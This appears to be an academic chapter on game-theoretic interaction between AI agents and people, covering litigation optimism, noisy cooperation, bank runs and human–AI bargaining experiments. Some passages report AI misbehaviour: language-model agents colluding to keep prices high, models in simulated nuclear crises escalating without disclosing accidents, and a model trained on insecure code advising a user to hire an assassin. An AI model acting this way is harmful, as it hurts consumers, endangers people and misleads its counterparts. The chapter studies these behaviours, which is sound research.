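A trial, a strike or a war costs both sides something, so there should be a settlement that leaves both better off. One explanation for why they fight anyway is mutual optimism, in which each side overrates its own chances. In a lawsuit, let p be the claimant's estimate of its chance of winning and q the defendant's estimate of its own chance. The claimant will accept any payment above p × the stake minus its legal costs. The defendant will pay anything up to (1 − q) × the stake plus its legal costs. Some payment suits both only if

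p + q − 1 < joint legal costs ÷ stake

The left side is the gap between the two estimates. It is zero when the parties agree, because their chances then add up to 1.

If a trial over a €1 million patent claim would cost each side €150,000, the joint costs are 30 percent of the stake. Both sides have seen the same six pieces of evidence, three favouring each side, all with a likelihood ratio of 2. A Bayesian who started from even odds would still give each side a 50 percent chance. But if the claimant gives good news its full weight and bad news half its weight, the three good signals multiply its odds by 8 and the three bad ones divide them by only 2.83. That leaves odds of 2.83 to 1, or a 74 percent chance of winning. A defendant who reasons the same way also puts its own chances at 74 percent, which gives the claimant only 26 percent. The two sides' estimates of the claimant's chances therefore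 differ by 48 points, more than the 30 percent of the stake they would save by settling, so the case goes to trial.

The table shows what changes if an AI agent with different habits decides for the defendant, assuming that the sides settle halfway between the least the claimant would accept and the most the defendant would pay.

| How the defendant's agent weighs news | Its estimate of its own chances | Gap | Result |
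|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts bad news | 74% | 48 points | Trial, which costs the defendant €650,000 on average |
| Weighs both equally | 50% | 24 points | Settlement at about €619,000 |
| Discounts good news | 26% | None | Settlement at about €739,000 |

Both agents avoid the trial, but the even-handed agent saves its principal about €31,000, while the pessimistic agent pays €89,000 more than the trial would have cost on average. A principal who judged agents by how many disputes they settled would miss this difference.

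More evidence widens the gap between two optimists. With ten signals for each side instead of three, each would be 97 percent confident, and the gap would be 94 points. The weights found in human studies of personal risk, roughly 0.68 and 0.54, produce smaller gaps. After three signals for each side the gap is 14 points, so the parties would settle, but after ten it is 45 points. A standing tilt, by contrast, produces a gap that doesn't change as balanced evidence arrives.

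Two fully rational sides that started with the same beliefs would not stay so far apart. Each would take the other's refusal to settle as a sign that its own case was weaker than it had thought. But a side that discounts bad news learns too little from the other's refusal, because that refusal is bad news.

A principal might still prefer a biased agent. Against an even-handed claimant, an optimistic agent lowers the defendant's payment from €500,000 to about €381,000, because it refuses to pay more than €411,000. Against an optimistic claimant, the defendant does better with an even-handed agent, as the table shows. The choice resembles the problem of the two bakers, since each principal wants to be the only one with an optimistic agent and both lose if both use one. Hadfield and Koh describe a similar game, in which people choose their agents' preferences before the agents bargain, and warn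 that it could become a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from agreement. In this example, the principals avoid that outcome if one can see the other's choice before making its own.

If both sides use copies of the same model, the result depends on the direction of the model's bias. If it is biased towards the side using it, both sides are optimistic and go to trial. If it is biased towards claimants, both copies estimate the claimant's chances at 74 percent. Because the estimates match, the sides settle for €739,000. The shared bias prevents a trial, but the defendant pays too much.

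### Cooperation when signals mislead

Partners who deal with each other repeatedly have to judge from imperfect signals whether the other side is still cooperating. A late delivery, for example, may be a breach of trust or an accident. We can add this uncertainty to the prisoner's dilemma described earlier by giving each friendly act a 2 percent chance of looking hostile to the other player, while hostile acts always look hostile.

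Players who never forgive cooperate until they see a hostile act and then defect forever, so a single misreading ends their cooperation. If each player has a 2 percent chance of misreading the other in any round, the chance that neither does is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96 percent. The first misreading comes after about 25 rounds on average (1 ÷ 0.0396), and fewer than 2 percent of such partnerships last 100 rounds.

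Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, delays the collapse but does not prevent it. After one misreading, the players take turns retaliating. Another misreading, on average 50 rounds later, makes both defect in the same round. They then keep defecting, because neither ever mistakes a defection for cooperation.

A Bayesian would not react so strongly to one bad signal. Suppose a player thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its partner has just turned hostile for good, and retaliates only if that probability rises above 50 percent. A hostile partner always looks hostile, and a friendly one looks hostile 2 percent of the time, so a hostile-looking act has a likelihood ratio of 50. One such act raises the probability of a hostile partner to 34 percent and two in a row raise it to 96 percent, so the Bayesian retaliates only after the second. If the second act looks friendly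 instead, the probability falls to zero, because a hostile partner never looks friendly.

A player that gives bad news one and a half times its proper weight becomes 78 percent sure that its partner is hostile after a single hostile-looking act, and retaliates at once. In this example, any weight above about 1.17 is enough to trigger immediate retaliation. Two players who both wait for a second bad signal cooperate for nearly 1,300 rounds on average, compared with 25 if they retaliate after the first. A player that gives bad news half its proper weight waits for three hostile-looking acts in a row. Misreadings are even less likely to end its cooperation, but a partner that really has turned hostile can exploit it for one more round.

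Partners can also repair cooperation after it breaks. Suppose each player cooperates with probability g after an act that looked hostile, and always cooperates after one that looked friendly. In the long run, each player cooperates in this share of rounds:

g ÷ (g + 0.02 × (1 − g))

If players never forgive hostile-looking acts, the share of the time they cooperate falls to zero. If they forgive 10 percent of these acts, they cooperate 85 percent of the time, and if they forgive a third, they cooperate 96 percent of the time.

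A player that forgives too often can be exploited. Someone who defects once against a cooperative partner earns 5 points in that round instead of 3. If they then go back to cooperating, they lose 3 points in the next round if the partner retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g. A single defection therefore lowers the defector's expected score as long as g is below a third.

Affonso's results, described earlier, suggest that some language models forgive far less than this. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after only 4.5 percent of its opponents' defections. If two copies kept responding to each other at the rates he measured, they would cooperate in only about 38 percent of rounds, even without any misreadings, because each occasional defection would usually start a long series of others. At Gemini 3 Flash's rates, the figure would be about 2 percent. If Opus 4.6 instead cooperated after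 a third of defections, its figure would rise from 38 to 82 percent. These figures are extrapolated from ten-round games, mostly against other opponents, so they don't predict how a real partnership would go. They do show why a model's behaviour after an apparent betrayal can matter more than how often it cooperates at the start.

### Cooperation at the customer's expense

Two competing shops that both keep their prices high are also cooperating, but their customers pay more as a result. Each shop would gain by undercutting the other, but both would earn less if both cut their prices. A shop that sees only its own sales may mistake a general fall in demand for a price cut by its rival. If it overreacts, it starts a price war, which is good for customers, whereas a more forgiving shop keeps its prices high.

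Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which separate AI agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level in repeated pricing games. Calvano and colleagues (2020) found this with Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates what each action earns and moves the estimate toward each new payoff. Fish and colleagues (2024) found it with language models. Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017.

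Fish and colleagues tested language models that are now several generations old. Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, so current models could collude on prices either more or less than the 2024 models did.

Later research on Q-learning and similar methods suggests that a reaction to bad news can also cause collusion. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), whose work Hadfield and Koh summarise, studied algorithms that trade a financial asset whose price also moves at random. An algorithm that loses money through bad luck while trading aggressively may stop doing so, and it then gets no new data to show that the loss was due to chance. Once all the algorithms trade cautiously, they share higher profits. Abada and Lambin (2023) similarly attribute collusion to too little experimentation, and found that forcing algorithms to experiment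 pushed prices toward the competitive level.

A player that overreacts to bad news abandons what it was doing when the news arrived, so overreaction can end either cooperation or competition. A language model with fixed weights cannot overreact in the same way, because it does not adjust its weights after each payoff. It could do something similar if its saved notes recorded that a price cut had once lost money and so it never tried another.

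### Simulated crises

Misleading signals are most dangerous in a military crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both models forecast the rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

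The simulation also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear threat or anything more severe, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the software would replace that choice with a more severe action. That model was told about the accident, but its rival saw only the more severe action.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts included this as an option to consider. Payne quotes models that treated a rival's accident as deliberate and compares this to the human habit of blaming other people's behaviour on their character instead of their circumstances.

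He does not count how often this happened, and it was not always a mistake. Claude's actions went further than its announcements in 60 to 70 percent of its moves at the middle and high levels of escalation. If at most 15 percent of moves were accidents, most of these surprises must have been deliberate, and a Bayesian would have assumed they were. GPT-5.2 went clearly beyond its announcements in only about 10 percent of its moves, so a surprise from GPT-5.2 was much more likely to be an accident. Comparing how rivals reacted to the two models would show whether they took this difference into account.

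Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 was too optimistic about its rivals. On a scale from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, their actions were on average 43 points more severe than it had forecast. Gemini overestimated its rivals' severity by an average of 55 points, and Claude's forecasts were nearly unbiased. These averages seem to reflect constant biases and do not show how a model reacts to news. They also depend on the opponents, since GPT-5.2 faced two models that were more aggressive than itself, while Claude and Gemini often faced GPT-5.2.

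Another of his measures, "optimism bias", exceeds 130 points for all three models. But it covers only the turns on which a model underestimated its rival, so it would be positive even for a forecaster that overestimated and underestimated its rival equally often.

The software itself treated good and bad news differently. Each model received a list of its rival's announcements and actions from the last five turns. A major nuclear escalation beyond the rival's announced intention stayed on a separate list and could remain there for more than ten turns. Payne designed this to imitate how people remember betrayals. Acts of restraint therefore disappeared from the context sooner than betrayals, so even a model that weighed everything in its context equally could have become more suspicious over time.

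None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The scoring may partly explain this, because the side that took the more severe action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Rivals de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions. For actions that used nuclear weapons, Payne gives the figure as 18 percent in one place and 14 percent in another.

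Some of the worst forecasts relied on good news that had been accurate until then. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. Late in two of the games with a deadline, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of threats without action and predicted that it would stop short of a nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 escalated sharply both times, and accidents then turned its choices into all-out nuclear war. Weighing the record evenly would not have prevented this error, because the approaching deadline had made the record a poor guide. The scenarios with deadlines also described greater threats, so the deadline may not have been the only cause.

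Payne's study has no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts played in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams, including their discussions.

This study comes closer to testing reactions to news. Between the two moves of the game, an American weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The researchers then randomly assigned each team to hear either that China was escalating or that it was trying to maintain the status quo. The message affected the choices of the experts and of all three models. But in their main comparison, Lamparth and colleagues report only whether the message had an effect, not its size. No group received a neutral message, so even the size of the effect would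 not show whether teams reacted more to the bad news or to the good.

Teams that had been restrained in the first move became aggressive in the second 65 percent of the time when played by experts, 73 percent when played by GPT-4 and 86 percent when played by GPT-4o. This could mean that GPT-4o reacted more strongly to the misfire and its aftermath, but the uncertainty is large, and a general preference for aggressive options would produce the same result. The models are also long out of date.

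In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight more recent models 76 scenarios about escalation and asked each model to recommend one of five options to a nuclear-armed state. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, and nearly all of those answers recommended a threat.

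In some versions, Jensen and colleagues added that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. Either the bad news or the suggestion of a nuclear strike could explain the increase. No version added good news. Changing the country had a larger effect, since the models recommended nuclear options 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may reflect real differences in strategy.

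None of these studies isolates how models react to news. They record actions more often than beliefs, and none compares good and bad reports of equal strength with a neutral one. Payne's published data could help, because they contain a forecast for every turn. A researcher could compare how much a model raises its next forecast when a rival acts more severely than expected with how much it lowers it when the rival acts less severely than expected by the same amount.

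### A run on an investment fund

In a financial panic, investors have to judge both the news and how others will react to it. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ex Machina*, a preliminary draft, studied this with Q-learning programs and language models. Fifty investors each hold one share in a fund, and 30 of them can either redeem it now for a payment of 1 or wait. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who redeem. In one version, it uses up 1.25 units of assets for every 1 it pays out. If n investors redeem, each investor who waits receives on average

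2θ × (50 − 1.25n) ÷ (50 − n)

where θ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the state of the economy. At θ = 0.7, an investor who waits receives 1.40 if nobody redeems but only 0.92 if the other 29 do. Everyone waiting is therefore an equilibrium, and so is everyone redeeming. This is true for any θ between 0.5 and about 0.76. Below that range redeeming is always better, and above it waiting is.

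Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of fund. An equity fund always pays the amount in the formula. A bond fund pays a larger amount with probability θ and nothing otherwise, and its average payment is the same. An investor who cares only about the average payment should treat the two funds alike.

With the equity fund, the Q-learning programs learned to redeem when the economy was weak (low θ) and to wait when it was strong (high θ). They switched near θ = 0.56, the point at which the two choices pay the same if each of the other investors is equally likely to redeem or wait. With the bond fund, nearly all of them still redeemed when θ rose above 0.76, the level beyond which waiting was better whatever the others did. Redemptions began to fall only when θ was between 0.8 and 0.9.

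The programs probably redeemed too often from the bond fund because of the way Q-learning handles a run of bad luck. Expectations about other investors cannot explain it, because a program that was the only active investor also redeemed far too often. In this experiment, the program moved its estimate of an action's value a tenth of the way toward each new payoff. At θ = 0.7, a lone investor who waits receives 2 with a probability of 70 percent and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.4. Four payoffs of zero in a row lower an estimate of 1.4 to 0.92, below the certain payment of 1 for redeeming. The program then redeems and tries waiting again only when it experiments at random, which becomes rare as training goes on. The equity fund has no such runs of bad luck.

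The program gives good and bad payoffs the same weight when it learns. It still ends up too pessimistic, because bad payoffs stop it from collecting the evidence that would correct its estimate. An analyst who saw only its choices could easily conclude that it overweighted bad news.

The language models, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, did not have to learn from experience because their prompts stated θ and the payoff formula. Anand and colleagues report that the models' choices did not depend on the type of fund. When redemptions cost the fund little, o3-mini with no record of earlier rounds redeemed if θ was below about 0.51 and waited if it was higher, which is close to the best result for the investors as a group. When the cost was high, it began to switch from redeeming to waiting at around 0.60, and some redemptions continued until θ reached about 0.85.

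The prompt gave the language models the probability of a loss, while the Q-learning programs had to learn it through losses, so this comparison does not show that language models are calmer investors. A fairer test would give a language model only a record of past payoffs. In another test, investors received slightly inaccurate private signals about the economy, and less accurate signals led to more redemptions. The paper reports this result only for Q-learning and does not compare good signals with bad ones. The study also had no human investors, so its suggestion that machines are more predictable than people remains untested.

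### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Each investor's mistake may be harmless if others make different mistakes. Suppose N agents estimate the same quantity, and each agent's error is the sum of a tilt t that they all share and an individual error e. The average error is

t + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) ÷ N

If the individual errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average across N agents has a standard deviation of σ ÷ √N. With σ = 10 points, that is 1 point for 100 agents and 0.1 points for 10,000. A shared tilt of 5 points remains 5 points however many agents there are.

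The agents may also share errors that vary from case to case, for instance because they all misunderstand the same report. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

With σ = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the standard deviation of the average is 5.5 points for 100 agents and hardly falls as more are added. The average of a million such agents is no more accurate than the average of three or four independent ones.

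In the redemption game, correlated errors can turn a few mistaken withdrawals into a run. Suppose the true value of θ is 0.61 and each of the 30 active investors redeems if their own estimate is below 0.56. If their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 16 percent of them, or roughly five investors, redeem on average. The others receive about 1.19 each, close to the 1.22 they would get if nobody redeemed. If all 30 use the same model and share one error with the same standard deviation, all of them redeem 16 percent of the time, and otherwise none do. In a run, they receive 1 each, and the 20 investors who could not redeem are left with about 0.76. The average number of redemptions is the same in both cases, so testing agents one at a time would not reveal the difference.

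Copies of a model do not always give the same answer. When Jensen and colleagues gave each escalation prompt five times, all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the prompts. Averaging over many copies removes this random variation but leaves the model's general tendency, such as GLM's 23 percent rate of nuclear recommendations.

Using different models helps only if they err differently. In the escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in their answers. When the question was whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, no pair differed significantly, because nearly every answer was no. If a shared answer like this were wrong, adding more models would not correct it. Models from different developers can also make the same mistake if they all read misleading text that someone has planted. Hadfield and Koh mention such manipulation as one way AI agents'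 errors could distort prices.

As in the patent case, the effect of a news asymmetry on prices depends on whom each agent favours. If agents give extra weight to news that is good for their own principals, agents whose principals would profit from a rise in a share price expect it to rise, and those whose principals would profit from a fall expect it to fall. If the numbers and stakes on both sides are similar, these errors largely cancel out in the price, although they would keep two parties to a lawsuit from settling. If all the agents instead give extra weight to good news about the company, the price will be too high. If the agents on both sides of a lawsuit shared a bias of that kind, the parties could still settle, but on terms that favour one of them.

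## What people and AI systems wrongly expect of each other

Players choose their moves by predicting what the other side will do, so a wrong prediction can hurt their results as much as a mistake in reasoning. People and AI systems may each expect the other to be more rational or kinder than it is. A person may also treat an AI agent as though it had human states such as tiredness or resentment. These errors affect play in different ways, and telling people that they face a machine does not correct them all.

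### When models misjudge how far people reason

In the beauty contest game, the guess closest to a set fraction of the average wins. Against Nagel's students, a guess of 0 would have lost to a guess of 22. An AI agent can make this mistake if it follows the reasoning all the way to 0 and assumes that everyone else will do the same. Suppose it plays the two-thirds version against nine people who guess 33 and eight who guess 22. If it guesses 0, the target is about 17.5 and the people who guessed 22 win. Any whole number from 15 to 21 would have beaten them, so the agent needed to reason only slightly further than they did, but it also had to know where they would stop.

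In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested how models adapt to different opponents. They gave five models the rules of 16 beauty contests that other researchers had run with people. Each prompt described the opponents, for instance as first-year economics students or as the audience of a game theory conference. Every model answered each prompt 50 times in separate sessions, without seeing any results.

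The models did adapt to their opponents. In one contest, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 25 on average against people with low scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short quiz whose questions have tempting wrong answers, and 0.4 against people with high scores. But the models usually guessed lower than people had. In the two-thirds contest against students, their averages ranged from 3 to 22, while Nagel's students had averaged 37. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) also reports an average of 37 for the choices players first suggested, though an earlier study with the same method found 44.

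Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than people do. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes the models as playing "too smart" and losing. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, reports that models often outperform people. The researchers never had models and people play each other, so the experiment didn't directly test either claim, but the published averages allow a rough check. The table shows the approximate winning number if one model joined 17 people who guessed as the original participants did.

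| Opponents and target | People's average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, half the average | 27 | 13 | 13 | 20 | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| Students, two-thirds | 37 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 22 | 15 | 3 |
| First-year economics students, two-thirds | 29 | 19 | 21 | 26 | 24 | 23 | 16 |
| Game theory conference, two-thirds | 19 | 12–13 | 15 | 21 | 22 | 7 | 1 |

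Someone who predicted the students' average of 37 perfectly would guess 24, so a guess below the human average does not show that a model overestimates people. Of the 20 averages in the table, 11 are below the winning number and 9 are above it. Only Llama guessed too low in all four contests. The two GPT models guessed too high in three of them, as if they underestimated how far people would reason.

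These results also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Alekseenko and colleagues rephrased it with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess against Nagel's students rose from 22, just below the winning number, to 34, well above it. The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents, so its guesses may partly reflect a role it was playing. Other model agents reasoned less deeply than people. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* puts them between level 0 and level 1.

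Larger models may be more likely to guess too low. In the same student contest, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters guessed 34, which was too high, while one with 405 billion guessed 18, which was too low. The models received no feedback, so the experiment does not show whether experience would improve their guesses. A developer could try adding records of similar people's guesses to the model's context.

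Thinking further never hurts in the two-player version, because the lower guess always wins. If the guesses are 20 and 40, their average is 30 and the target, two-thirds of that, is 20. For any two different guesses, the target is below their midpoint and therefore closer to the lower one. Guessing 0 can tie but never lose, so it is a weakly dominant strategy.

In the two-player guessing game, 0 is the dominant strategy because no other guess does better, whatever the opponent chooses. None of the models' 500 answers explained this, according to GPT-4o, which the researchers used to classify them. Gemini guessed 23 on average against students and 6 against a conference audience. People often miss the dominant strategy too. Alekseenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel (2008) in which only 10 percent of students and 37 percent of a conference audience chose 0.

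### People who expect machines to play perfectly

To study the same problem from the human side, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play the two-thirds contest in groups of three for a prize of £3. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. This within-subject design let the researchers compare each student's two guesses, so differences between students could not produce the gap between guesses against people and guesses against LLMs.

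The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. Half of them guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38 percent guessed higher, by 7 points on average. Only 4 percent chose 0 against people, compared with 15 percent against the models, and these choices account for much of the difference between the average guesses.

Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six explained that a model could reason its way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number, so that all three players would share the prize. Any shared number would split the prize, but at 0 nobody can win by going lower.

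Practice may explain part of the difference, because everyone played against people first. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several other versions before the relevant contest against people. In those sessions, the gap between the averages was only 4 points and not statistically significant. The share choosing 0 still rose from 6 to 17 percent, but the rise was just short of significance (p = 0.066).

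The students who expected perfect play were wrong, since both models had guessed 50, but this mistake did not make them lose. With two rivals at 50, a guess of 0 brings the average down to 33 and the target to 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any guess below 50 would have won. In a larger group, the same belief would make them lose. Against 17 copies of a model that guesses 50, a person who guesses 0 loses because the target is about 31, which is closer to 50.

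This experiment cannot show whether experience corrects the belief, because the students learned the models' guesses only at the end. It also used ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. A newer model might guess much lower, which could make the same expectations more accurate.

### Kindness that people expect but do not return

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues tested this in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021) by having people play several one-shot games with either another person or an AI system that imitated human choices. In the trust game, the first player can stop, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then either shares, which gives each of them 70, or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing.

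In a trust game, second players expected trust from an AI system about as often as from a person (83 and 79 percent). But once their partner had trusted them, 75 percent shared with a person and only 34 percent with the AI system. In a prisoner's dilemma, 36 percent cooperated with the AI system and 49 percent with a person. Even among players who expected their partner to cooperate, 54 percent cooperated with the AI system and 71 percent with a person.

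A wish to beat the AI system does not explain these results. In another game, a player who betrayed a cooperative partner would have earned 50 points instead of 100, and the partner would have earned nothing. Here, 80 percent of people cooperated with the AI system and 86 percent with a person, which was not a significant difference. People exploited the AI system when they gained by doing so, and they reported guilt about exploiting people but not AI.

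These people did not misjudge the machine, so correcting their beliefs would not make them more cooperative. An AI agent would be mistaken, however, if it expected people to treat it as they treat each other. If it moves first in the trust game and expects 75 percent of people to share, trusting them seems to be worth 52.5 points on average, much more than the certain 30 it gets by stopping. If only 34 percent share, trusting them is worth about 24 points, and the agent should stop. It should trust people only if at least 43 percent of them will share.

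Making an agent kinder may not help. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), 1,152 people played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Partners exchanged messages before choosing, and people knew whether they faced a person or a machine. The machines were language models with one of three personas. Cooperative agents tried to help their partner, selfish agents cared only about their own payoff, and fair agents balanced their partner's interests with their own, giving slightly more weight to their own.

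People cooperated about as much with fair agents as with other people (the difference was 0.11 standard deviations and not significant). They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents and almost one standard deviation less with selfish ones. People were split over whether to repay the cooperative agents or exploit them.

Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with the fair agents, which occasionally broke their promises, rather than with the cooperative agents, which always kept them. The broken promises may not be the reason, because the personas also differed in what they wrote and in how often they reached agreements. Fear of retaliation is also a poor explanation, since the partner changed every round. The best predictor of a person's cooperation was how much they thought other participants cooperated, and people gave the highest estimates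 for fair agents.

### What disclosure changes

When people do not know which of their partners are machines, they can attribute the machines' generosity to people. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this with 675 people. In each round, a selector could keep 10 points or invest them in one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received 30 points and decided how many to return. Some candidates were people, and others were copies of GPT-4o with different invented personalities.

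In the first experiment, nobody knew that bots were taking part. The bots returned about 19 points on average and people about 11. The bots' messages were more than twice as long as people's, so selectors could have learned to recognise generous candidates. But they chose people and bots about equally often, and expected only 14 points back from the bots. Their estimates for human candidates rose from 12 points in the first round to 14 in the last, although people returned only 10 by then. Selectors in groups without bots made fewer poor choices and judged the candidates accurately.

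In the second experiment, Jiang and colleagues labelled the bots for some of the groups. The labels initially made selectors less likely to choose bots. Selectors who invested chose a human candidate 59 percent of the time in the first two rounds, but only 42 percent in the last five. By the end, selectors expected about 18 points from bots and 13 from people, much closer to what each returned. The labels did not significantly reduce the tendency to expect too much of people. Without labels, experience had not corrected beliefs about the bots, because selectors did not connect the bots' higher returns with a separate kind of candidate.

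Disclosure seems to have the opposite effect when people can gain by exploiting a machine. Karpus and colleagues cite a study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) in which an algorithm could get people to cooperate over repeated rounds until they learned that it was a machine. A selector who learns which candidates are bots can use that knowledge to find a generous partner, while a second player in the trust game can use it to take the points with less guilt. A firm that must disclose its AI agent should therefore expect the effect to depend on whether the other side profits by choosing the agent or by betraying it.

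### Bargaining with a model

People also offer less to an AI agent in negotiations. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people at the University of Osaka divide 100 points over up to three alternating offers. Each delay cut the value of the first player's share to 60 percent and the value of the second player's share to 40 percent. One group bargained with each other. A second group bargained with GPT-5.4, and nobody received the model's points. A third group also bargained with GPT-5.4, but the model's points could determine another participant's pay.

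If both sides care only about points, the second player can get just 16 by refusing the first offer, so the first player needs to offer only 16. People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to the model. People who moved first earned more with the lower offers, averaging 56.3 points against the model and 51.4 against another person. When the model's points could go to a participant, the average offer barely changed, at 38.3.

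People would have been wrong to expect GPT-5.4 to care only about points. It refused 41 of the 260 opening offers it received, and in 40 of those cases it then proposed a split that would have given it less, after the delay, than the offer it had refused. A person who offered it 16 points, expecting a rational machine to accept them, would therefore have risked a refusal.

GPT-5.4 did not treat people as perfectly rational either. It opened with an offer of 40 points in 253 of 260 cases. The second player could not gain by refusing, because after one refusal all 100 points would be worth only 40 to them. People had expected more generous offers from the model, but most accepted. Across all rounds, they accepted about 86 percent of the model's offers below 50 and about 85 percent of such offers from other people. Acceptance of these offers from the model rose to 98 percent when its points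 could go to another participant.

Experience changed how people played over ten rounds. Opening offers fell at a similar rate in every group, and by the later rounds people accepted nearly all of the model's offers below 50. But Fu and colleagues asked people to predict the model's offers only before the first round, so the experiment does not show how much their expectations improved. People had also learned the game's payoffs by playing, which could explain much of the change.

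### Tiredness and resentment

None of these experiments tested whether people play differently because they think an AI agent gets tired or holds a grudge. The researchers did not ask about tiredness or vary what people believed about it. The closest evidence is about related beliefs and feelings. In a survey after the experiment with the three personas, Wang and colleagues found that people rated all the agents below humans in the ability to feel. In Osaka, people reported less anger and disappointment when bargaining with the model than with a person, and in the last five rounds they were more willing to accept low offers from the model. Fu and colleagues suggest that people saw a model's low offer as less intentional. These results give no sign that people generally treat a model as they would an offended human.

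Such a belief could be expensive in the contest of endurance described earlier. There, a person pays €10,000 a day to compete for a €100,000 prize and should stay only while they think the agent's chance of quitting that day is above 10 percent. Suppose the person is 90 percent sure that the AI agent will wear out like a human opponent, with a 15 percent chance of quitting each day. If the agent never quits, a Bayesian who started with this belief would stay for ten days and spend as much as the prize is worth. Someone who thought the agent was growing more tired every day could stay even longer.

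To test whether people bargain harder against an AI agent they believe is tired, a researcher could tell half of the participants that the agent has been negotiating for twelve hours and the other half that it has just started. The agent would behave the same way in both groups. If the first group held out longer or made lower offers, the likely cause would be their belief that the agent was tired.

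Alekseenko and colleagues told five models that their opponents were angry, sad or neither. All five guessed higher against angry opponents than against neutral ones, which is reasonable because angry people reasoned less deeply in the original human experiment. Four also guessed higher against sad opponents, although that experiment found no evidence that sadness made people play worse. Gemini's average rose from about 0 to 14. The models may have exaggerated the effect of sadness, but the prompt also placed them in the same group as their opponents, so they could have been acting sad themselves.

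People who expect an AI agent to resent past treatment can predict its behavior correctly for the wrong reason. Someone who took advantage of a purchasing agent last month might begin the next negotiation with a concession to make peace. If the agent starts with a fresh context and no notes, the concession is wasted. If its software supplies a record of the earlier deal, the agent may well bargain harder, much as Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection in Affonso's games. A person notified that the other side is an AI agent can't tell which to expect without also knowing what the agent's software saves between negotiations.

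## Choosing a model of an AI agent for strategic analysis

To predict how a negotiation or a price war will end, an analyst needs a model of the AI agent that is simple enough to calculate with. Economists already have models of fully rational players and of people, so the easiest course is to apply one of these to the agent. How well this works depends on the question, because a model that predicts average results may be useless for predicting what an opponent can exploit.

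### The case against relabelling

Hadfield and Koh argue against relabelling for four reasons. They admit that it is tempting, since language models often choose like textbook agents and often show human biases when they don't.

One difficulty in choosing a model is that the evidence is thin. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether AI models have stable preferences. Hadfield and Koh add that few studies had examined whether AI models hold stable beliefs, or what they believe about other players' beliefs. There are many more experiments now, but their results often don't hold in other settings. For example, the same Llama model cooperated consistently in one public goods game but rarely in Affonso's games.

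AI systems also change quickly. GPT-5 Mini cooperated far less often than GPT-4o Mini, so parameters estimated from one version may be wrong for the next.

The third reason is that interaction can magnify small differences. Suppose two shops use pricing agents, and each agent sets its markup at €1 plus a fraction of the rival's markup. If the fraction is 0.8, both markups settle at €5. If it is 0.9, they settle at €10. An analyst who assumed 0.8 when the true fraction was 0.9 would predict half the actual markup. But interaction does not always magnify errors. If each agent instead subtracted that fraction of the rival's markup from €1, both markups would settle at €0.56 with a fraction of 0.8 and €0.53 with 0.9.

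Finally, nobody can be sure what an AI agent is trying to achieve. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. The model then advised a user with marital problems to hire an assassin, although it had not been trained to give such advice.

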